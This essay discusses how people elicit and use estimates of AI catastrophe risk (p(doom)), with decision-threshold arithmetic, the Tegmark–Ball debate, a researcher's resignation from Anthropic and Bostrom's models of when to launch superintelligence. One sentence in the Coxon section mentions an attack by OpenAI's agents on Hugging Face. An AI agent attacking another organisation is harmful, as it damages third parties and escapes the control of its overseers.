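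The tournament shows that people can give a number and still learn something more useful than the number. One participant found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined p(doom), but he learned from the argument that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century. The tournament did not test whether private forecasts are better than public ones, since it had no comparison group that skipped the private stage.

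### The minimum policy question

Yudkowsky suggests that people who want to exchange informative statements should instead ask each other, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Arnold, who reprinted the thread, likes this question and accepts "nothing" as an answer. He admits it is noticeably harder to answer than p(doom), for which most people already have a rough figure in mind.

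One reply to Arnold's post shows how much the question can bring out. The commenter believes that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence and that people would then lose control. If building AGI requires systems many times larger than today's, he wants China and the United States to enforce a permanent worldwide halt by military treaty. If someone could build it by adapting existing models for less than $50 million, he would give up on the halt, because he thinks that perhaps no policy would be enough. Others could investigate whether AGI could be built for that little, but they wouldn't have known that the answer mattered to him if he had only said "90%".

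1a3orn objects that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means. It could mean a UN treaty, US regulation, or a plan somehow implanted in the minds of the top twenty people at each of the top twenty AI companies. The difference matters because someone who answers "stop building it" may believe that the implanted plan would work perfectly and that a UN treaty would be worthless.

1a3orn also asks why it should be a single policy, when several weak measures might be enough together. Another reader replied that "do X and Y" is itself a policy, which seems to answer the objection. The word "necessary" is a bigger problem, because if someone thinks any one of thirteen measures would work, then none of them is necessary, and strictly they have no answer to give. It would be better to ask for a minimal *sufficient* policy, one that would be enough but would stop being enough without any one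 of its parts.

Other readers complained that the question treats preventing extinction as all or nothing. Every policy leaves some risk, they said, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether "prevent" means reducing it to 50%, 10% or 1%. Another reader found this objection unhelpfully intellectual. If someone asks how to fix a door, this reader argued, you tell them to replace the hinge without adding that a new hinge has only some probability of working.

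The reply to him was that fixing a door is much easier than predicting the future. If you had asked someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years, they couldn't have offered a guarantee, and they would have been foolish to aim for the minimum. But they could have answered if you had asked which policies would do most for peace between the two countries, and how.

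The door comparison is fair when both people already agree on how much risk is acceptable. But readers of the thread disagreed about what Yudkowsky would accept. One suggested that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution that left the chance of doom at 50% or less, but couldn't find the source. A person could recommend completely different policies for those two targets, so the question has to include the target.

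A usable version would be, "What could the US and Chinese governments do together that would bring this risk below 1%, and how would it work?" The governments and the 1% are examples. Someone who already puts the risk below 1% can answer "nothing", and someone who thinks no agreement would be enough can say so. The answer depends on how likely the person already thinks catastrophe is, so this question works best as a follow-up to asking for their p(doom), not as a replacement.

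### How to ask

A good way to start is to say why you want the estimate. "I'm deciding whether to sign this petition" and "I'm writing an article about you" call for different answers, and a person who has to guess your purpose may guess wrong. If you can't think of a purpose, you can usually skip the question.

The next step is to ask what the person expects to happen and why, and what would make it better or worse, before asking for any number. It also helps to ask what has changed their mind. Suppose someone once put the odds of extinction at 99 to 1, then read about a promising safety technique and lowered them to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, and a questioner who stops there will learn only that he is pessimistic. If she asks what changed his mind, she will hear about a technique that multiplied his estimate of the odds of human survival by eleven, and she might want to read about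 it.

Asking for the number first, as the partial defense does, can make sense because it is quick and leads to "why?". In a short conversation with a stranger, that may be worth the risk of anchoring. In a group with more time, everyone can privately write down a range and their reasons, then share the reasons, and only afterwards the ranges. That way, first answers can't depend on what others said, and nobody spends the first half hour defending a figure.

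An estimate can be a range. Arnold advises people not to give a more precise p(doom) than they can credibly back up, and thinks most should say something like "I don't know, somewhere between X and Y". He prefers this to words like "very unlikely", because people mean different things by them. If someone finds even a range difficult, you can ask for the lowest and highest estimates they could hear from a friend without objecting. An upper or lower bound alone is fine too. One commenter tells ordinary people only that his figure is above 1%, and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing on its next flight would not take off.

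An interviewer should also accept a refusal, and not treat it as a hidden low or high estimate. Nanda gave his reasons for refusing, so an interviewer could then have asked what he *was* confident about.

Put together, it might sound like this:

> I'm trying to find out whether we disagree about [how dangerous AI is] or only about [what to do]. What do you expect to happen, and what would change that? If you have a rough range for [AI systems taking control by 2040], I'd like to hear it, but it's fine if you don't.

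**In a private talk**, even this may be too formal. King recommends ordinary language with people who don't think in probabilities. A commenter on Arnold's post suggests asking whether they expect everyone to be dead within a few decades because of AI. People can answer "probably not", "it depends on whether China slows down", or "I don't think we'll literally die, but...". After an answer like the last one, it helps to stop talking and listen. Arnold's ranges are useful if the conversation then depends on how unlikely "probably not" is.

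**In a job interview**, the interviewer has power over the candidate. A candidate at an AI company may fear that a high number sounds disloyal, and a candidate at a safety organization may fear that a low one sounds ignorant. The commenter who lowered his probabilities did so by accident, with people he only wanted to keep interested, and a candidate who needs the job is even more likely to do it. So interviewers should not ask for a number unless the job involves forecasting. They can learn more by asking which argument about AI risk the candidate used to accept and no longer does. If the job does involve forecasting, they should give every candidate the same written question, and a colleague can cover up the figures while the panel grades the reasoning.

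**On a broadcast**, the host should send the question in advance, let the guest decline off air, and keep the guest's definition attached to the number in any clip. A headline turned Christiano's careful 50% into "doom" within a week. Ideally, the guest also writes down an estimate before hearing the host's. That is difficult on *Doom Debates*, because Shapira says openly that he asks guests why their p(doom) isn't above 50% like his and tries to change their minds. This is fair to guests who know what they have agreed to, but their answers aren't independent of his estimate.

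One of Shapira's guests, Liam Robins, had published a post called "My P(doom) is 3.38%" before he came on the show. During their conversation, his estimate rose from about 3% to about 8%. Some of that rise could have come from the pressure of arguing with the host on camera. But viewers can compare the new figure with the one he had published, and the show notes link to the paper that changed his mind about whether AI systems will turn out aligned by default, so viewers can read it and decide whether it should change their minds too.

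**In a survey**, respondents should answer alone, before any discussion, and be free to skip the number. The surveyors can ask a random half to answer in percentages and the rest as "1 in X", and publish both results even if they differ widely. Further questions about reasons and conditions would help, but each one will make some respondents lose patience. In 2023 Rob Bensinger made a chart covering many parts of people's views on AI. Arnold thinks it is too complex for regular use and would suit only a one-time survey that takes a fair amount of effort. An annual survey would do better with two questions than with twenty, because more people would finish it.

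## Testing whether the difference would change a decision

Nadia thinks there's a 5% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if her country built it. Omar says 15% and Petra says 50%. They mean the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions, so their estimates conflict. Before arguing about them, they should find out whether any of them would act differently with someone else's estimate.

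Suppose their government has to choose between building superintelligence and giving it up for good. All three friends agree on what the outcomes are worth. Building it is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. Giving it up is worth 80, because people would keep the AI they already have but miss some cures and a lot of wealth.

Building is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. Nadia puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, Omar at 15% and Petra at 50%, so on average building is worth 95 to Nadia, 85 to Omar and 50 to Petra. Giving it up is worth 80 to everyone, so Nadia and Omar would build and Petra would not. Omar's estimate is three times Nadia's, but resolving that difference wouldn't change what either of them would do. They should both be talking to Petra instead, because her estimate leads to a different decision.

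### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the probability at which the better of two options changes. In this example it's 20%, because at that risk building is worth exactly 80. In general, let G be the value of proceeding if it succeeds, S the value of declining, and p the probability of catastrophe if we proceed. Proceeding is worth (1 − p) × G on average, which is more than S when

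p < 1 − S/G

Only the ratio S/G matters, so people need to estimate how good a world without superintelligence would be compared with one where superintelligence goes well, but not the absolute value of either.

| Value of declining, as a share of success (S/G) | Decision threshold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 97% | 3% |
| 99% | 1% |

People can disagree about this share too. A parent whose child has an incurable disease may think much worse of a world without superintelligence than a healthy person does. Suppose Omar decides that such a world would be 97% as good. His threshold drops to 3%, so he now sides with Petra while still putting the risk at 15%, and he would do so even if Nadia talked him down to 5%. He and Nadia should discuss what people would lose by giving up superintelligence rather than how hard superintelligence is to align.

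Most people won't want to fill in a formula over dinner, but they can learn much the same thing by asking each other, "What would you do if you had my number?" If Petra says she would build at 5%, the probability is her crux. She might instead say she would still refuse, because no government has the right to take that gamble for everyone on Earth. In that case the probability isn't her crux, and the formula doesn't describe her view because it only compares averages.

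The risk in the formula has to be the risk *if we proceed*. An overall p(doom) is too low for this purpose if it includes a good chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Declining may not be safe either. If there is a 10% chance that another country builds superintelligence anyway and destroys everyone, then declining is worth 72 instead of 80, and the threshold rises to 28%. Real governments also have more than two options, and models of when to build superintelligence include the option of waiting and building it later.

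How far the estimates are from the threshold also matters. Someone who puts the risk at 19% would build and someone who puts it at 21% would not. But if the true risk is 21%, building is worth 79 and declining is worth 80, so building by mistake loses only 1. If the true risk is 50%, the same mistake loses 30.

### When the choice is about effort

Few people will ever decide whether to build superintelligence, but more will decide whether to fund a research team, support a law or change careers. These choices depend on the risk reduction, meaning how much an action would lower the probability of catastrophe. That may or may not depend on how high the probability is to begin with.

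If two people agree that a safety project would reduce risk by one percentage point, they should value it equally, even if one expects the risk to fall from 60% to 59% and the other from 2% to 1%. In both cases, the project raises humanity's chance of surviving by one percentage point.

Now suppose the project removes a tenth of the risk, perhaps because it fixes one in ten of the ways that alignment could fail. That's five percentage points for Petra, who puts the risk at 50%, and a tenth of a point for someone who puts it at 1%. The project is worth fifty times as much to Petra, so the two could reasonably disagree about whether to fund it or buy malaria nets instead.

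Other projects help mainly when the outcome could go either way. If alignment is easy, humanity would have survived without them, and if it's hopelessly hard, they don't save anyone. A simple way to model such a project is to multiply the odds of survival by a fixed factor, such as 1.5.

| Risk before the project | Points removed if it always removes one | Points removed if it removes a tenth of the risk | Points removed if it multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5 |
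|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 | 0.5 |

In the last column, the project's expected benefit is small for an optimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and for a pessimist who puts it at 99%, but large for someone at 50%. The project adds the same amount in every row to the log odds of survival, the scale on which Yudkowsky proposed to measure dignity. But it saves far more lives on average in the middle row.

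Before two people argue about whether the risk is 1% or 50%, they should ask how much the project would change that risk. They may find that they also disagree about the project's effect, or that this is their only disagreement.

### "Precise P(doom) isn't very important"

The LessWrong post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* claims that it makes little difference where the risk of AI catastrophe lies between 1% and 99%. The post argues that even a 1% chance would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each seem less likely than that to cause an existential catastrophe. It also argues that safety researchers need to try as many things as possible, quickly, and challenges readers to name a project they would leave out if the risk were 1–10% but include if it were 90–99%.

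Giving up superintelligence is such a project. With S/G at 0.8, it's a bad idea if the risk is 10% and a very good one if the risk is 90%. The author seems to have had research projects in mind, and the claim is much more reasonable for those because they sacrifice very little compared with the whole future. If a measure sacrifices a thousandth of the future's value and removes a tenth of the risk, it's worth having at any starting risk above about 1%, so nearly everyone in the author's range should support it. Shapira and his guest Liam Robins also discussed policies that make sense at every level of p(doom).

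Robins moved his estimate from about 3% to about 8%, a change Shapira calls huge because the odds nearly tripled. Whether it should change what Robins recommends about a policy depends on the policy's downsides, which determine how high the risk must be to justify it. If that threshold is 20%, he should recommend the same thing as before, but if it's 5%, he should now recommend the opposite.

One commenter compared humanity to someone stuck in a car with no brakes, heading down a steep road towards a cliff. The commenter argued that it matters a lot whether we have a minute or ten days, but that the chance of dying in the crash only has to be large enough to get us to act. That's true if all we can do is try harder to stop the car. But if a passenger can also jump out, probably breaking a leg, his decision depends on how likely the crash is to kill him. Jumping would make sense if that chance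 were 90%, but not if it were 1%.

The strongest disagreement under the post came from a commenter who works on prioritization, deciding how much money and effort each problem should get. They would rather have robust, widely believed estimates of the risk than billions of dollars for reducing it. Such estimates would help set budgets and, more importantly, help determine whether some actions are good or bad. For example, a company deciding whether to race has to compare the danger of an accident with the danger that someone else develops the technology first and misuses it.

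A small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a government thinks the risk from building is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. The average is 27.5%, so building is worth 72.5. Declining is worth 80, so the government declines. If researchers could find out which figure is right, the government would build at 5% and get 95, or decline at 50% and get 80, for an average of 87.5. The research is therefore worth 7.5, nearly a tenth of the 80 the government would otherwise get. If the two possible figures were 5% and 15%, the government would build in either case, and the research would be worth nothing to this decision.

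The author replied that a risk above 1% is enough to tell which actions are good, and that in a perfect world it would make researchers, companies and governments very cautious. Perhaps it would, but "very cautious" could mean six months of extra testing or a permanent ban, and someone who puts the risk at 1% may disagree with someone who puts it at 50% about which is right.

The author also makes an arithmetic mistake in saying that going from 10% to 1% and going from 99% to 90% each make the expected value of the future ten times larger.

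| Change in risk | Change in the chance of survival | Points gained | Chance of survival multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 90% to 99% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 99% to 90% | 1% to 10% | 9 | 10 |

Only the second change does that. In the first, the risk becomes ten times smaller, but humanity was already likely to survive, so the value of the future rises by only a tenth. The corrected figures still support the argument, because both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival and are therefore worth the same amount. But they don't show that the same work would add nine points in both worlds. Someone who puts the risk at 99% probably thinks the problem is extremely hard, and may expect a research program that would add nine points in an easier world to add almost none in this one.

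Another commenter pointed out that the biggest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because the value of the work depends on the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the work can remove. Suppose the risk from AI is 5% and a donation would remove a thousandth of it. If the risk from pandemics is 0.5% and the same donation would remove a tenth of it, the donation would do ten times as much good against pandemics. The author agreed that this matters, but didn't know of any work estimating how much different projects reduce p(doom).

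How precise an estimate has to be depends on where the threshold is. Omar's 15% and Petra's 50% differ by less than a factor of four but are on opposite sides of the 20% threshold, whereas 1% and 15% differ by a factor of fifteen and are on the same side. The same commenter said that precision beyond an order of magnitude probably doesn't matter, and the author accepted this as a better way of putting the original claim, but these examples show that it's still not quite right.

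### Max Tegmark and Dean Ball

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated whether to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can develop it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had published a statement calling for such a ban. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the statement. After the debate, Shapira said in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* that their policy recommendations were "totally downstream" of their p(doom)s. He thought that if their estimates met halfway, at perhaps 25% or 40%, they would start proposing very similar policies.

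Ball and Tegmark were estimating slightly different things. Ball said "sub 1%" and then 0.01% "or something like that", for AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people. Tegmark's figure of over 90% was for losing control, and it assumed that companies could keep legally launching whatever they built. He described himself as quite optimistic overall, partly because he doesn't think China would allow a race to build something that could overthrow the Communist Party. His overall estimate might therefore be much lower, but you need the conditional one to decide whether to regulate.

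These differences don't matter much to the test. Any threshold between 1% and 90% would put the two men on opposite sides, so the gap between their estimates could explain their whole disagreement. Some of what Ball said supports this. He granted that the dangers are possible but said he just gives them a lower probability. He also said that drug-style regulation has an enormous cost and that he doesn't think we have the evidence to justify it. Someone who reasons like that should change his mind if the risk turns out to be high enough.

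So let's give Ball Tegmark's number and see which of his objections are left.

Ball argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would probably also cover useful systems, such as one that solves the open problems in mathematics and speeds up science without endangering anyone. This is a serious cost if the risk is 0.01%. If it's 90%, most people would give up the mathematics. (Tegmark thinks the law could avoid defining superintelligence and just require companies to show that their systems won't cause certain harms, such as overthrowing the government.)

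Ball also worried about who would sit on the regulator. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court votes in public on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support the law, but he wouldn't worry about the outcome, because he expects all nine justices to vote no. He does worry that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties would block a harmless model because it might put people out of work. This objection also gets weaker as the risk rises, since blocking a few harmless models matters less when the dangerous ones are likely to kill us.

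His other objections don't depend on a low probability of catastrophe. He thinks researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it's safe, so under a ban only a specially approved group could do the research. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments, which he considers dangerous too. His nightmare is a tyranny in which a few people control the instruments of force and a large underclass has little power over its own life, and he thinks licensing could make this substantially more likely. If such a tyranny were permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also doubts other countries would cooperate with a ban, and thinks badly designed regulation could make AI less safe.

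As a made-up example, suppose Tegmark and Ball both put the risk of AI takeover at 40%, one of Shapira's halfway figures, and both believe a ban would halve it to 20%. Suppose also that Tegmark expects no tyranny from the ban, while Ball thinks it would add a 25% chance of permanent tyranny. Tegmark would support the ban, but Ball would still oppose it because he would expect it to raise the total risk to 45%. If Ball put the risk of takeover at 90%, he would support the ban because it would lower the total to 70%. Under these assumptions, Ball's estimate of takeover risk matters a lot to his decision, but meeting halfway wouldn't produce the agreement that Shapira predicts.

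We should also try the swap the other way. If Tegmark believed Ball's 0.01%, he would presumably stop calling the race to superintelligence a suicide race. But he has other reasons for opposing it. He said that once superintelligence exists, nobody could earn money and everyone would depend on handouts from the government or a technology executive. He also said that nuclear companies must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before they can start building a reactor. Ball's 0.01% is also one in 10,000, and for something far worse than a meltdown, so Tegmark could want safety standards for AI even if he accepted Ball's number.

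Tegmark and Ball may already be fairly close on light requirements. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with a single rule requiring companies to make a good quantitative case, before they launch a system, that it won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he could be open, depending on the specifics, to guarantees from AI companies based on tests of their models.

Their different estimates probably explain why Tegmark is willing to accept the downsides of a ban and Ball isn't, but not why Ball expects those downsides to include tyranny. Ball himself said the crux was whether some group of people should have to give approval before anyone may build superintelligence. It would help to ask him at what probability of catastrophe he would accept such a rule, and what the rule would have to look like.

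### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, on pretraining, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but did not resign. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply, which included the estimate of more than 10% within the next decade.

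Coxon didn't give a p(doom), so we can't say he left because his was higher. He said what people in the industry believe *could* happen, which is compatible with a probability of 2% or 80%. Hubinger gave a number, but it was his own estimate and not that of his employer, Anthropic. The summary above The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly attributes it to Anthropic, while the article itself correctly attributes it to Hubinger. They were also talking about different periods. Coxon's ended with the decade, little more than three years away, while Hubinger's was ten years.

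Both men were talking about future AI, not today's models. Hubinger called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Coxon told CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" right now, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. When an interviewer raised the word "doomer", Coxon said he is one if it means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

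So there is no evidence that their numbers differ much, and it may not matter if they do. Both men clearly think the danger is large enough to shape their careers. If Coxon had told Hubinger that the risk was 20% rather than 10%, that alone probably wouldn't have made Hubinger leave, because he might well have concluded that his alignment work was twice as important.

A more likely crux is whether a relatively careful company reduces the risk by staying in the race. Two researchers, Ines and Kofi, might both put the risk of extinction at 30%. Ines thinks that if the careful company stopped, less careful ones would lead the field and the risk would rise to 35%. Kofi thinks that its rivals would feel less pressure, the government would pay attention, and the risk would fall to 25%. So Ines wants the company to continue and Kofi wants it to stop, and they would still disagree if they both started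 from 60% and expected the same five-point changes.

Anthropic's position is close to Ines's. In February 2026 it removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks of its models, and argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. Coxon thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that attempting to solve alignment at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He doesn't have that confidence, partly because he is optimistic about coordination. He believes the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July made agreements between American companies more achievable, though he doesn't think the world is on track to prevent a global race.

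He also suspects that people inside the companies exaggerate the alternative. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he describes what sometimes feels like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson asks why an explosion in AI capabilities would make everyone safer just because it began at Anthropic. This is a fair question for Ines, because how careful the builders were makes little difference if nobody can control a superintelligence.

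Coxon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may not be far apart on coordination. Amodei was among more than 1,000 technology employees who called on Washington in July to support a coordinated slowdown, and he later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him. They seem to differ mainly on what a person should do while there is no agreement to slow down.

The two men's jobs matter as well. Coxon's work made models more capable, and Hubinger's is meant to make them safer. If both believe that more capable models bring the danger closer, the same p(doom) is a reason for Coxon to quit and for Hubinger to keep working. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains that after years of studying AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

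But the job can't be the whole explanation, because people who work on safety leave too. About two weeks before Coxon's resignation was widely reported, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Someone who believes this may reasonably expect to reduce the risk more from outside, where they can pressure all the companies at once.

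Some reasons for leaving have nothing to do with reducing the risk. Coxon said he thought, "I can't be part of this anymore." A person can refuse to do something even if a colleague will do it instead. He also objected that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", which is a complaint about who gets to decide. Lowering his estimate from 20% to 5% might not resolve that complaint, just as a lower estimate wouldn't satisfy Petra if she thought no government had the right to gamble with everyone's lives.

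Some reasons for staying also have little to do with safety. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* adds two other beliefs, that the benefits outweigh the danger and that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares makes his warning harder to dismiss as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, but it doesn't show whether he is right about the race.

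### Whether governments should intervene

People often assume that someone with a high p(doom) will want the government to take control of AI and that someone with a low one will want it to stay away. Suppose a government is considering a law that would put the most advanced AI development under state control, and consider two people who think about it like this:

| | Risk without state control | Risk with state control | Supports state control? |
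|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 60% | 70% | No |
| Marek | 5% | 2% | Yes, if it costs less than about 3% of the future's value |

Lena's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is twelve times Marek's, but she is the one who opposes the law. She thinks that officials don't understand alignment, that they would hand the project to the military, and that secrecy would stop outside researchers from finding mistakes. Marek thinks the companies are fairly careful but that each cuts corners because it fears the others. He thinks a law that binds all of them would remove that fear, and he'd happily give up a little for it.

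One LessWrong commenter made the same point about actual policy, complaining that people there tend to treat p(doom) as the main factor in whether to support strong government involvement, when it's only one of many. It also matters how harmful you think the race is, whether companies are able and willing to be cautious, and whether governments would come to understand the problem and care about it. Ball and Benton disagree about how cautious companies would be. Ball suspects no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the government, while Benton thinks competition makes all of them spend too little on safety.

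The same argument applies to much more drastic proposals. Some people favor an international treaty against dangerous AI that governments would use force to uphold if necessary, even against a country that hadn't signed it. One LessWrong user found it very weird to imagine that the difference between a 10% and a 90% risk this century could decide whether someone supports such a treaty. Another agreed, and pointed out that governments have long considered airstrikes on nuclear enrichment facilities, even though one more country with nuclear weapons creates far less than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe.

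A critic of the proposal replied that people were treating nuclear war as if it would reset the risk from AI to zero. The survivors would still have to deal with AI, would probably find it harder to cooperate, and might hate the word "alignment" if the war had started over it. Someone who expects this could put the risk from AI at 90% and still oppose the treaty, because a war could kill a great many people and leave that risk just as high.

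If Marek wants to change Lena's mind, he would do better to ask her which government projects she is thinking of, and whether she can name any that the government ran more carefully than a private company would have. Even if he talked her down from 60% to 5%, she might still think that state control would make things worse.

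## Applying the test to building, delaying or stopping

People who agree that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone could still disagree about whether to launch it. They might differ on whether a successful launch would cure aging or mainly make people richer, and on whether to count only people who are alive now or also everyone who could be born later. In models of this choice built by philosophers and economists, the highest risk worth taking can be below 10% or close to 100%, depending on the assumptions.

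### Would launching lengthen people's lives?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many people to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure their diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

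In his simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Launching raises the average length of life that people have left, adjusted for its quality, if

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here p is the probability that the launch kills everyone. A person's chance of dying each year is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it.

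Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying lives another 1/m years on average. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, so m0 is 1/40, or 2.5%. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average, so m1 is about 1/1,400. If life is equally good in both cases, q0 and q1 cancel out, and the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the general threshold formula, with 40 years as the value of declining and 1,400 as the value of success. At a risk of 97%, people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, slightly more than 40.

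If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 67%. A 10% risk is below all these limits. In this model, 10% would be too high only if a successful launch added less than about four and a half years to the average life and didn't improve its quality.

The p in the formula is the probability of extinction, so an estimate of AI takeover shouldn't be used for it. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could gain from launching even if misalignment were nearly certain. But a failure could also be worse than death. One LessWrong reader worried that many people might end up in servitude they couldn't escape. If a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch are good, the limit would drop from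 97% to 49%.

### How long to wait

Bostrom also models a delay, since few people think the only options are to launch today or never. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 10% risk falls to 9% after one year and 8.1% after two. But everyone who dies before the launch misses the 1,400 years.

In this model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

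where r measures how fast the risk falls. If research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). If today's risk is already below p*, the best delay is zero. Otherwise it is ln(p0/p*)/r years, where p0 is the risk today. These formulas are a rearrangement of the one in Bostrom's appendix, and they give the following delays:

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
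|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | none | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In the 10% row, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting one year lowers the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, so waiting loses more lives than it is expected to save. If research removes half the risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by five points, which outweighs the deaths. After 1.6 years the risk is down to 3.4%, and waiting longer would lose more lives than it is expected to save.

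Very slow progress also favors an early launch, because there is little to wait for. Two people could both put today's risk at 50% and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how quickly safety research reduces it. In the model, someone who expects research to remove 1% of the risk each year should launch at once, while someone who expects 10% should wait more than nine years.

The model overstates how many people will die in the next few years, and this changes the best delay at the 10% estimate. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year because that produces a life expectancy of 40 years, but most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If the formula uses 0.8% instead of 2.5%, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay at a 10% risk is about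 four years instead of none. It would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older.

Bostrom then considers what happens if people care less about distant years, which makes the 1,400 years count for much less. With a discount rate of 3%, meaning that each year counts about 3% less than the year before, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. At a 10% risk, it's still best to launch immediately. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people then want the better life to start sooner.

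Bostrom also doubts that safety research would progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. It can also be best to reach AGI *faster*, so that the waiting time comes at the stage when it improves safety most. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

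That advice depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. A company that has raced to AGI may have rivals a few months behind, and Bostrom himself says current leads are only that long. If a long pause turned out to be impossible then, racing to AGI would have been a mistake.

A further model includes safety tests, but the tests are weak and nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so it usually passes. Repeated tests still help, because a system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe will fail most of them. The best plan is then to decide based on the results, for example by launching after several passes and waiting after failures, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

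### Objections and Bostrom's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI but finds the paper's position abhorrent. He objects mainly that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. People alive today can care about those who will live in 300 years, as Häggström does, but the models give that concern no weight.

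One LessWrong reader tested how much this omission matters. He supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations, and looked for the latest launch date they would accept. If the risk starts at 10% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about themselves would launch immediately. People willing to make this sacrifice would accept a wait of up to 6.6 years, which would cut the risk to 5%. So even a fairly modest concern for future people changes the result.

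Häggström's second objection is about consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to risk surgery, whereas launching superintelligence would impose its risk on eight billion people, including those who had refused. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, but he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He also thinks that if you asked people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they'd accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject the whole idea. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though a plausible one.

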